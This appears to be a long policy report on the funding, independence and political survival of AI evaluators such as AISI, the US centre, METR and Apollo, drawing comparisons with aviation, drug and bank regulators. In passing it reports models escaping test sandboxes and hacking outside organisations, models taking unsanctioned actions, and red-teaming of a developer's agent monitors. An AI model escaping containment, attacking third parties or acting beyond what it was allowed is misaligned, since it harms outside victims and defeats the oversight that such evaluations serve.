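| METR at Anthropic | None | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors |
| METR at OpenAI | None | OpenAI, with METR's agreement | METR's donors |

Almost everywhere, the developer has a large say in who evaluates it, and this matters even when the evaluator is honest. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff". He proposes government licensing as a remedy, but this would help only if the officials who grant licences could recognise when an evaluator was rubber-stamping.

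There is good experimental evidence for Freedman's worry from pollution auditing. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to re-measure a sample of their results. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the central fund from that of the re-measuring. But it is a strong reason to prefer a system where companies don't choose their own auditors.

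A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, would fail that standard. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, which is led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since late 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If Accenture wrote a damning report, it would risk a commercial relationship much larger than the evaluation work.

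Anthropic said that it was paying because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". A pooled fund could work like the one in Gujarat. Developers would pay into it, and a public body would assign evaluators and repeat some of their tests, which would require technical staff.

### What the companies let outsiders see

METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that those tests were not audits and didn't provide meaningful oversight.

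In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic staff may talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in a few categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

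METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. In the bottom tier, groups such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the government examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI developer, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He is right that six people can't get through the volume of documents, but with free access they may still find more than a larger team that sees only what the company selects. The bigger difference is that a bank can't legally dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR.

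OpenAI's version is narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these agreements fall well short of that pledge. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR had proposed a broader survey, but will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises.

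Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a company can limit a report without vetoing it. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The confirmation rule is a reasonable protection against gossip, but it can also keep out facts that only insiders know.

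Insiders may be getting more cautious anyway. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them said publicly that they thought the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who saw the firings will probably be more reluctant to share concerns with Apollo.

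Evaluators also have to stay on good terms with the companies. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the project, including its decision to offer companies a "silent exit option". If a company can drop out quietly, readers can't tell whether a missing company was too busy or had something to hide.

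Some critics think AI evaluation itself does harm. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations by Apollo, METR and AISI have ended up helping the AI companies. METR's public criticism of Anthropic counts against the strongest version of this view. A milder version is harder to dismiss, since a company can advertise that METR is on the premises even if METR has not had time to examine the model that matters. The objection applies to private evaluators as well as AISI, so replacing AISI with them would not answer it.

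### Tests that reached real victims

Testing a model for hacking ability is dangerous, and several organisations made mistakes doing it in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests it ran with Irregular. The models should have been in sealed test environments, but they reached the open internet. Anthropic paused its external cyber testing and announced on 31 August that it had resumed with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026).

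A private evaluator, a public institute and a developer have all had trouble controlling the models they were testing, so the private evaluator's trouble does not by itself show that governments should keep this work in-house. AISI, the public institute, reported in August that models had taken unsanctioned actions in its tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

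METR (2026) reported that a first scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking anyone. This doesn't show that METR is more careful than Irregular or AISI, because nobody has published how many risky tests each of them ran, and an evaluator that specialises in hacking will have more chances for an accident. METR had other security problems. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and they later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they saw nothing sensitive.

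The incidents show that containing a model takes different skills from measuring what it can do. An evaluator might design an excellent hacking test but run it on a badly isolated network. A government that hires an evaluator should therefore inspect the test environment as well as the results, which requires a security engineer who knows how models escape.

An evaluator also has to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which company made it, and they discuss it by codename. There is no obvious reason a private body can't do this as well as a public one, although a government can prosecute an official who leaks.

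### What the Boeing 737 MAX shows about delegation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, delegates on a much larger scale. It has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. Under rules from 2005, it can authorise a unit of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw it.

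Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's command. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the plane's horizontal stabiliser at a time, from 0.6 degrees to as much as 2.5. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. Faulty sensor readings then triggered the software on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

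The FAA delegated without keeping enough people who understood the whole system, which is a more precise lesson than the usual one that it delegated too much. An FAA engineer who had known what the new MCAS could do might well have asked what would happen if its sensor failed. Congress seems to have drawn this lesson, because its December 2020 reform kept delegation and strengthened the supervisors. The FAA now has to approve the individual members of a manufacturer's unit. Before it delegates work on a critical feature, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

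Better supervisors might not have been enough, since a regulator with expertise is harder to fool but can still be fooled. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

METR isn't part of Anthropic and takes none of its money, so it has less reason to hide a problem than Boeing's employees did. But the FAA's delegates applied detailed rules that engineers had refined over decades, while AI evaluators are still inventing theirs. A supervisor therefore has to judge whether the test itself makes sense, which takes more skill than checking whether somebody followed a procedure. If Apollo reports that a model's reasoning would reveal any attempt at sabotage, somebody at the US centre has to know which kinds of sabotage the test could have missed.

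### Is an evaluator cheaper than a government team?

Published figures suggest that independent evaluators can replace government staff only to a small extent. *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile by Impala, which compiles data on non-profits, puts METR's 2025 operating budget at about $8.2 million. *Regulating AI Agents* counted 30 staff at METR.

| Organisation | Annual budget | Total staff | Cost per person |
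|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | $8.2m | 30 | $273,000 |
| AISI, 2026/27 plan | $80m | About 250 | $322,000 |
| AVERI, plan | $6.5m | 14 | $464,000 |

METR's figure leaves out its free use of models, which could be worth a lot, and its costs have probably risen along with AI salaries. AISI's figure includes grants to outside researchers and some computing. Without these costs, AISI might well cost less per person than METR, as one would expect from its lower salaries. The difference is too small and uncertain to decide the matter.

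Access has a larger effect on value for money. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. At $273,000 a year, three weeks of work cost about $16,000. That is inexpensive for useful oversight, but the work could not have happened at any price if Anthropic had refused access.

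METR may also need further donations less than it did before. If it spreads the $71 million over three years, it will have about $24 million a year, almost three times its 2025 budget. At $273,000 per person, that would pay for 87 people, and METR has fewer than 50. Barnes writes that finding excellent researchers is the main limit on METR's growth, and that fundraising limits recruitment only "to some degree". Another $1 million would do more at a smaller evaluator that has good candidates but no money to hire them, provided that an AI company will give it access.

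Supervising outside testing adds to its cost. Suppose outsiders run 100 evaluations a year and the US centre repeats ten of them. If a government tester can complete two a year, that takes five people. Another five might inspect test environments, review methods and advise on thresholds. At the $250,000 per technical employee assumed earlier, these ten people would cost $2.5 million a year, about a quarter of what Congress allows the centre. Outside evaluators could then give the centre much more testing to draw on, but without those ten people the government would have to accept their results unchecked, much as it now accepts the companies'.

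## Does the capacity survive a change of government?

The capacity has survived so far, though with serious damage in the US. Both AISI and the US centre have survived a change of ruling party and still test models. But the US centre has lost much of its influence and, since June 2026, its freedom to publish results. That happened well over a year after Donald Trump returned to office, once AI models had become dangerous enough for more powerful agencies to want control of the testing. Donors should therefore worry about more than elections and whether an institute still exists, because an institute can keep its budget and still lose its staff, its mandate or its freedom to publish.

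### The US centre since 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had given NIST much of its testing agenda. The following month, the press reported that planned job cuts could gut the centre. NIST then dismissed dozens of probationary employees, and others took the government's offer of paid resignation. It is unclear how many of them worked on AI testing.

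The centre survived the change of government fairly well. Officials said its new name, adopted in June 2025, reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, but Obernolte told a hearing in January 2026 that it had kept "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also gave it more to do, including evaluating leading models for national security risks.

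In April 2026, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of the centre's director within days. Accounts of his removal differ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him four days after he started. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been acting head of the centre since then.

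#### The June order and the publishing halt

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. According to a letter from Republican senator Budd to two White House officials (Budd, 2026), the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. They would also decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would decide when to share the test results with developers and researchers. Under the order, the government also asks companies to voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners.

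About a week later, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. They included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says the centre was still testing models internally. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The White House had also made the centre take down an announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The section on AI threats in a national security memo from the same week as the order named security officials but not the centre.

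There is a reasonable argument for withholding dangerous details, but it doesn't justify withholding every assessment. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals choose a model, and AISI withholds some results for similar reasons. Budd pointed out that the centre's public reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and he asked the White House to let it keep publishing as far as possible.

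The halt has also lasted longer than its stated purpose seemed to require. By early August the White House had finished the voluntary testing framework that the order called for, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The centre was still not publishing in November, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. Outsiders can't easily check the new framework either. In September the administration agreed to release documents about it to Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, but later declined to produce the key ones (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

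#### From the Commerce Department towards the White House

The centre had less influence as well as less publicity. In June the government forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The centre seems to have tested one of those models days earlier, but Transformer reports that the results had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the centre.

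In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the science director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information, adds that six months earlier Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre, which would have been around the time Burns lost his job.

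The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. This may mean the October plan has been partly carried out. Some critics fear the White House could now alter or mute findings that the AI industry dislikes, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

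An institute's closeness to the top of government is not necessarily harmful. In Britain, Jade Leung split her time between AISI and Number 10 from August 2025 and reported directly to the Prime Minister (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). AISI kept publishing throughout. An informal reporting line is more worrying at an institute that can't publish, because nobody outside could tell if an official changed a result.

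By then the centre also had its third name, presumably because Trump had signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). A few days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, so none of the four comes from the Commerce Department.

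### AISI under three prime ministers

AISI's closest equivalent to Trump's return was the July 2024 election, when Labour under Keir Starmer defeated the Conservatives, who had created the institute. Labour was friendly to AISI. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025) complained that ministers had still not introduced a bill. AISI therefore kept its place in government but never got the legal powers that such a law might have given it.

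Labour changed AISI's remit and gave it its present name in February 2025. The technology secretary wanted it to do what most people would expect of such a body, and told a security conference that its staff were scientists, not politicians (Kyle, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). AISI gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry, and closer ties with defence scientists. Kyle also said that AISI's work "won't change" (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). This was roughly true of its tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks, which were already central to its work. The new remit excluded bias and freedom of speech, which kept AISI away from the subjects on which parties disagree most.

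#### Losing a department

Andy Burnham, also from Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished AISI's parent department, DSIT, on his first day. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet confirms that DSIT's functions went to other departments. Most science and innovation policy went to the business ministry, and digital services went to the culture ministry. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy.

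For AISI this was more of a promotion than a demotion. Its new home also has an AI Taskforce to run the government's overall strategy, and the AI minister now attends cabinet. The move still carried risks. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that a new department costs at least £15 million upfront and far more in lost productivity. Most of that cost would fall outside AISI. But if the move distracted the small institute's managers for six months, hiring could slow for just as long, while developers were releasing more dangerous models.

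Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* notes that DSIT had a reputation as a successful department, but that reputation did not save it. Burnham wanted a different structure, and a British prime minister can usually rearrange departments without a new law. He could just as easily have put AISI somewhere much less useful.

AISI's leaders changed too. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). By November AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. De Zoete had been an AI adviser to Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who created the institute. It is a good sign for AISI's durability that someone with that background can help run it under Labour.

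#### The letter to Burnham

In September the leader of the Liberal Democrats, Ed Davey, questioned Burnham in Parliament about the report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Cabinet Office publicly defended AISI as the best-funded institute of its kind and said AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* notes that the Financial Times described AI as "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office.

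That changed in late November, after a cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry and a letter from AISI. Its directors briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They thought AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain about this. They also wrote that AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They thought current safety methods had serious limitations and that there was no reliable evidence these methods would work on much more capable systems.

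Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs on 30 November and asked AISI to publish it. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also commits AISI to publishing details of proposed international standards.

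The letter is good evidence that AISI has influence but weaker evidence that it is independent, because the warning Burnham asked to have published supported his own policy. He might have been less willing to ask for publication if AISI had concluded that the government's AI plans were dangerous.

### How much has survived?

The table scores each institute on what has happened since January 2025. "Weakened" means that the institute still has something useful left.

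| | US centre | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Kept | Kept, with more promised |
| Staff | Weakened | Kept, under new leaders |
| Mandate | Weakened | Kept, with a clearer security focus |
| Independence to publish | Lost since June 2026 | Kept, but not seriously tested |

Congress has not cut the centre's annual $10 million, despite the centre's political difficulties. Transformer reports that the centre also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal government technology. The loan is spread over two years, so the centre has about $15 million this year. When the loan runs out, the centre will have a third less to spend unless Congress makes up the difference.

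It is harder to judge whether the centre has kept its staff. It has lost three leaders since February 2025, including Elizabeth Kelly, but that doesn't show whether the people who run the tests have left. According to Transformer, in July it still had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning its language models. However, the Associated Press reports departures, and moving three more senior people to the White House could leave gaps in such a small team.

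The centre's mandate is weaker because other agencies now lead on measuring cyber abilities, even if the centre keeps helping them. Lawyers could fairly object that it never had a full mandate, since no law defines its job. The White House could change that job so quickly largely because there was no such law.

AISI's record looks better partly because it has faced easier tests. Burnham succeeded a prime minister from his own party, and the 2024 change of party brought in a government that wanted more AI regulation. AISI has not yet faced a government hostile to its work. The US centre came through a change to an administration that opposed much of its predecessor's work on AI, and did so surprisingly well, but it suffered more in 2026, when the administration decided that the centre's work mattered.

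### Which protections work?

#### Statute

Many of the centre's supporters want to write it into law. At the January hearing, Obernolte said it was unhealthy for every new administration to create its own agency, and Kratsios agreed that the centre should have a legal basis. In August five Democratic senators called for a lasting legal framework for testing models. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that a statute would protect the centre from political influence and help it recruit, since people would have less reason to fear that it would suddenly be abolished.

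The history of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is a warning against relying on a statute alone. Congress created OTA by law in 1972 to get neutral advice on science and technology, and a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw it. By the mid-1990s it had well over 100 staff and a budget of about $22 million, roughly twice what Congress now gives the US centre, even before adjusting for inflation.

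Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut the cost of government, including Congress's own. They gave OTA no money for the next year beyond what it needed to close, and it shut in September 1995. The law that created OTA is still in force, so it has a mandate, but it has had no staff or budget for more than 30 years.

Congress closed OTA despite its neutrality and small budget. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA had learned to stay neutral because it served committees with members from both parties. Neutrality made its advice more credible, but it may also have left OTA with few defenders, because no party or industry would lose much when it closed. Closing it saved very little, but it let the new majority show that Congress was making sacrifices too.

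A president can also dismantle an agency that Congress has established by law. USAID, the foreign aid agency, had a legal basis from 1998, but the Trump administration shut down most of it in 2025 without Congress repealing the law behind it.

A statute is still worth having because it would make the centre harder to abolish and give its defenders grounds to sue. Members of Congress could also ask why officials were not carrying out the tasks it required. But what the statute says matters as much as the legal status it gives the centre. Kratsios told the January hearing that the centre should focus on standards because that was what NIST was really good at. A law that followed his view might protect the standards work and leave out most of the testing. To protect what the centre lost in June, a law would need to require it to publish its results, except for classified details.

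#### Multi-year budgets

AISI has a four-year spending plan, while the US centre depends on a new decision by Congress every year. A multi-year plan lets managers offer longer contracts and start projects that take several years. AISI's plan also seems to have stayed in place after the department that drew it up ceased to exist.

AISI's plan runs until March 2030, and Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, so a new government might control only the last few months of the plan. That is decent protection for a public body, but it is not a legal guarantee, because a new government can reopen the plan and the Treasury can find savings at any time.

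In the United States, stopgap spending laws give the centre crude protection. They keep it small, but they also keep it running without anyone having to win a vote on it specifically. OTA did not have this protection because its opponents had enough votes to pass a bill.

#### A security remit

Security is popular with every party, and a security remit has probably helped AISI in Britain. The institute could drop the word "safety" from its name and still do most of its old work under ministers who wanted to talk about weapons and crime. A new government would find it awkward to cut a body with "security" in its name shortly after a major cyberattack.

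In the US, the same argument counted against the centre. Once officials saw testing as a matter of national security, the security agencies had a strong claim to run it. The NSA has far more money and more hacking experts than a small office at a standards agency. A security remit therefore protects testing better than it protects the institute that does it, and may well make publishing harder, because security agencies prefer to work in secret. AISI has avoided this so far, perhaps because it built up its own expertise and ties to the intelligence agencies before those agencies took much interest in testing.

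#### Support from industry

AI companies have lobbied for the centre. In June OpenAI called for it to have more money and responsibilities, and OpenAI officials discussed with the administration the importance of preserving it. Companies have their own reasons to prefer a civilian tester that works by agreement. The NSA, for example, might be quicker than the centre to tell the president that a model is too dangerous to release.

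OpenAI's support didn't stop the publishing halt or restore the removed announcement. Support from particular companies can also be a liability when a government is feuding with one of them, as it was for Burns. A donor shouldn't count on AI companies to defend an institute whose job is to find faults in their products.

#### Public concern

Public concern may have helped AISI more in a week than any formal protection. Burnham took personal charge of AI after the attack on the welfare ministry, in which he said the attackers had used AI tools. He turned to AISI for advice because it had a letter and a team of experts ready.

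Public alarm doesn't always benefit the existing institute, though. Americans were also growing more anxious about AI in 2026, and Trump responded with a new task force and a voluntary agreement with companies. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Concern also fades, so an institute funded because of one frightening month may have to defend its budget two years later, when voters are worried about something else.

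An institute is probably best protected by a statute that requires publication, a budget set for several years, and a strong enough reputation for its work that politicians need it in a crisis. AISI has the budget and the reputation. The US centre arguably has only the reputation, which is harder to maintain when it can't show anyone its results.

### What is a five-year investment worth?

Suppose a donor spends $5 million upfront to give an institute a new testing team for five years. If the team survives, it does $1 million worth of work each year. If it fails in any year, that year's work and all later work are lost. When the yearly chance of survival is *p*, the expected number of years of work is

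*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴ + *p*⁵.

At 90%, this comes to about 3.7 years. At 70%, it comes to 1.9 years, a little over half as much. A difference of 20 percentage points in the yearly figure has this large an effect because the team faces the risk again every year.

| Yearly chance of survival | Chance of lasting all five years | Expected years of work | Cost per expected year, all paid upfront | Cost per expected year, paid yearly |
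|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.0 | $1.00m | $1.00m |
| 90% | 59% | 3.7 | $1.36m | $1.11m |
| 70% | 17% | 1.9 | $2.58m | $1.43m |

The last column shows what happens if the donor pays $1 million at the start of each year and stops when the team fails. The donor then loses at most one year's money. At a 70% chance of survival, this cuts the cost of a year's work by almost half. But a good researcher may not leave a secure job for a post with one year's funding. The donor can promise five years of support as long as the team still exists and can do its work, which gives the researcher most of the same security.

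Neither the 70% nor the 90% figure comes from data, because there is hardly any. Each institute has existed for about three years, which makes six years of combined experience without a closure. The chance of that is about 53% if the yearly chance of survival is 90%, and about 12% if it is 70%. The record therefore favours the higher figure but doesn't rule out the lower one.

That calculation counts only closures, and the US centre's recent history shows that this is too optimistic. Suppose that public reports account for 40% of the centre's value to a donor, because outside researchers, companies and legislators can use them. If the centre stays open but stops publishing for all five years, the donor gets the equivalent of three years of work instead of five. That is about the same loss as the donor would expect if the centre had an 83% chance of surviving each year.

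An institute can also lose its budget, staff, mandate or independence to publish. If each had a 90% chance of surviving the year, and the four risks were unrelated, the institute would have a 66% chance of keeping all of them. In practice the risks are linked, since a hostile government may attack several at once. This makes an institute more likely to keep all four in a given year, but it also means that an institute that loses one is more likely to lose others.

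Some of the value can survive a closure. Testers can take their skills to METR or a university, and anyone can keep using open-source software such as Inspect. If 30% of the value continued after a failure, the expected return at a 70% survival chance would rise from 1.9 years of work to 2.9. A donor worried about politics should therefore favour training, published methods and shared tools over anything that works only inside one institute.

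The same uncertainty lowers the expected return on advocacy. If Congress had only a 70% chance of renewing the centre's $17 million increase each year, a $1 million campaign would have to raise the chance of success by 2.7 percentage points to break even over three years, compared with 2 points if renewal were certain.

Assuming a constant yearly risk is a simplification, because the timing of the risk matters. Suppose a donor funds a team at the US centre for five years from January 2027, and the only danger is a 50% chance that the next president closes it at the start of 2029. The donor can expect two certain years plus half of the other three, or 3.5 years of work. If the same danger came at the start of 2027, the donor could expect only 2.5 years. But a donor who relied on the electoral calendar would have been badly wrong about the centre, which survived the change of president in 2025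 and then lost its freedom to publish in the middle of the term.

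## Did better-funded regulators in other fields oversee better?

Better-funded regulators mostly did oversee better, though the evidence is stronger for adding staff than for reforming pay. When an American bank regulator lost nearly all its supervisors in 1983, the savings banks it oversaw took bigger risks and more of them failed. The US drug regulator reviewed new drugs faster after it hired more people. The effect of the 2002 pay reform at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is less clear. All three regulators could block or punish the firms they oversaw, which AISI and the US centre can't do, so these cases are a better guide to the EU's AI Office than to either of them.

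Regulators usually count their output, such as reviews finished or cases brought, because the harm they prevent is hard to see. The US centre's 40-odd evaluations are output, while an outcome would be a weakness that a developer fixed before criminals found it. More money usually buys more output, so a donor learns most from the few studies that measured outcomes.

### The savings banks that lost their supervisors

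The best evidence on outcomes comes from the relocation of a savings bank regulator. In September 1983 the regional body that supervised savings banks in Texas, Arkansas and three nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas with a few months' notice. It offered its staff little help with relocating, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned, including the chief, which left two field supervisors to oversee almost 500 savings banks.

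Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treated the move to Dallas as a natural experiment. The main reason for the move was that Dallas was easier to reach, which was unrelated to the banks' health, and the rules stayed the same. They compared federally chartered savings banks in the district with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the supervisors left.

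The unsupervised banks shifted into riskier property loans and investments, which by the end of 1985 made up about seven percentage points more of their assets than they otherwise would have. The average savings bank had capital of only about 3.5% of its assets, so losing half of those extra loans and investments would have wiped it out. The unsupervised banks also grew 15% to 21% faster than others and used accounting tricks to make their capital look healthier. The extra risk-taking stopped in 1986, when other districts sent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week inspection.

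Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion, or $146 million for each person who resigned. But the estimate seems to apply a five-point rise in the chance of failure to all of the district's savings banks, although the study measured risk-taking only at the 170 or so with federal charters. Counting only those would give eight or nine failures and about $1.9 billion. Both figures leave out the extra cost of banks that would have failed anyway but were closed too late.

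The local economy is unlikely to explain the result, even though Texas had an oil and property boom at the time. Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, since neither state produced much oil, and still found more risk-taking in Arkansas. They also found no such change at commercial banks in the same district, which had different supervisors.

A bigger limitation for a donor is that the district lost nearly all its supervisors, so the study measures the value of having supervisors at all, while a donor wants to know what a few more would add. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) comes closer to answering that question. It compares the largest banks in each region, which get more of the supervisors' time, with similar banks that rank lower in their own regions. The banks that got more attention held loans that were less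 risky, without growing more slowly or earning less. However, Kandrac and Schlusche mention work by Agarwal and colleagues (2014) that found no relationship between the number of examiners and how lenient regulators were.

### Faster drug reviews

Until 1992, taxpayers alone paid for drug reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Then Congress let the agency charge companies a fee for each application and hire more reviewers with the money. In return, the FDA had to review nine out of ten drugs on time, within six months for the most important drugs and 12 months (later ten) for the rest. The median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the new law, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians.

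*Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) studied 843 applications that companies submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2000 to see whether it mattered who paid for the review staff. Reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. The amount of money for staff appeared to matter much more than whether it came from drug companies or taxpayers.

The estimate of 3.3 months saved per hundred staff can't hold at every staffing level. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 people in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. At that rate, the additional staff would have cut reviews by 45 months, longer than the whole process took in 1987. The first hundred recruits may have helped more than the last hundred, or the deadlines may have accounted for some of the reduction. Staffing evidently still mattered, since Olson found that heavier workloads went with longer reviews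 even after the fees arrived, according to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research.

Faster reviews get good drugs to patients sooner, but a hurried reviewer may miss a danger, so review time alone doesn't show whether patients are better off. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated both effects. It found that faster access under the fee system gave patients an estimated 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while dangerous drugs took away at most about 56,000.

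The figure for losses is pessimistic in one way, because Philipson and colleagues blamed the fee system for every drug later withdrawn and assumed that those drugs had helped nobody, but it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. The figure for gains is also less reliable than it looks, because they converted economic benefits into years of life rather than counting patients who survived. The fees probably did more good than harm, but the ratio is very uncertain.

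#### What the deadlines did

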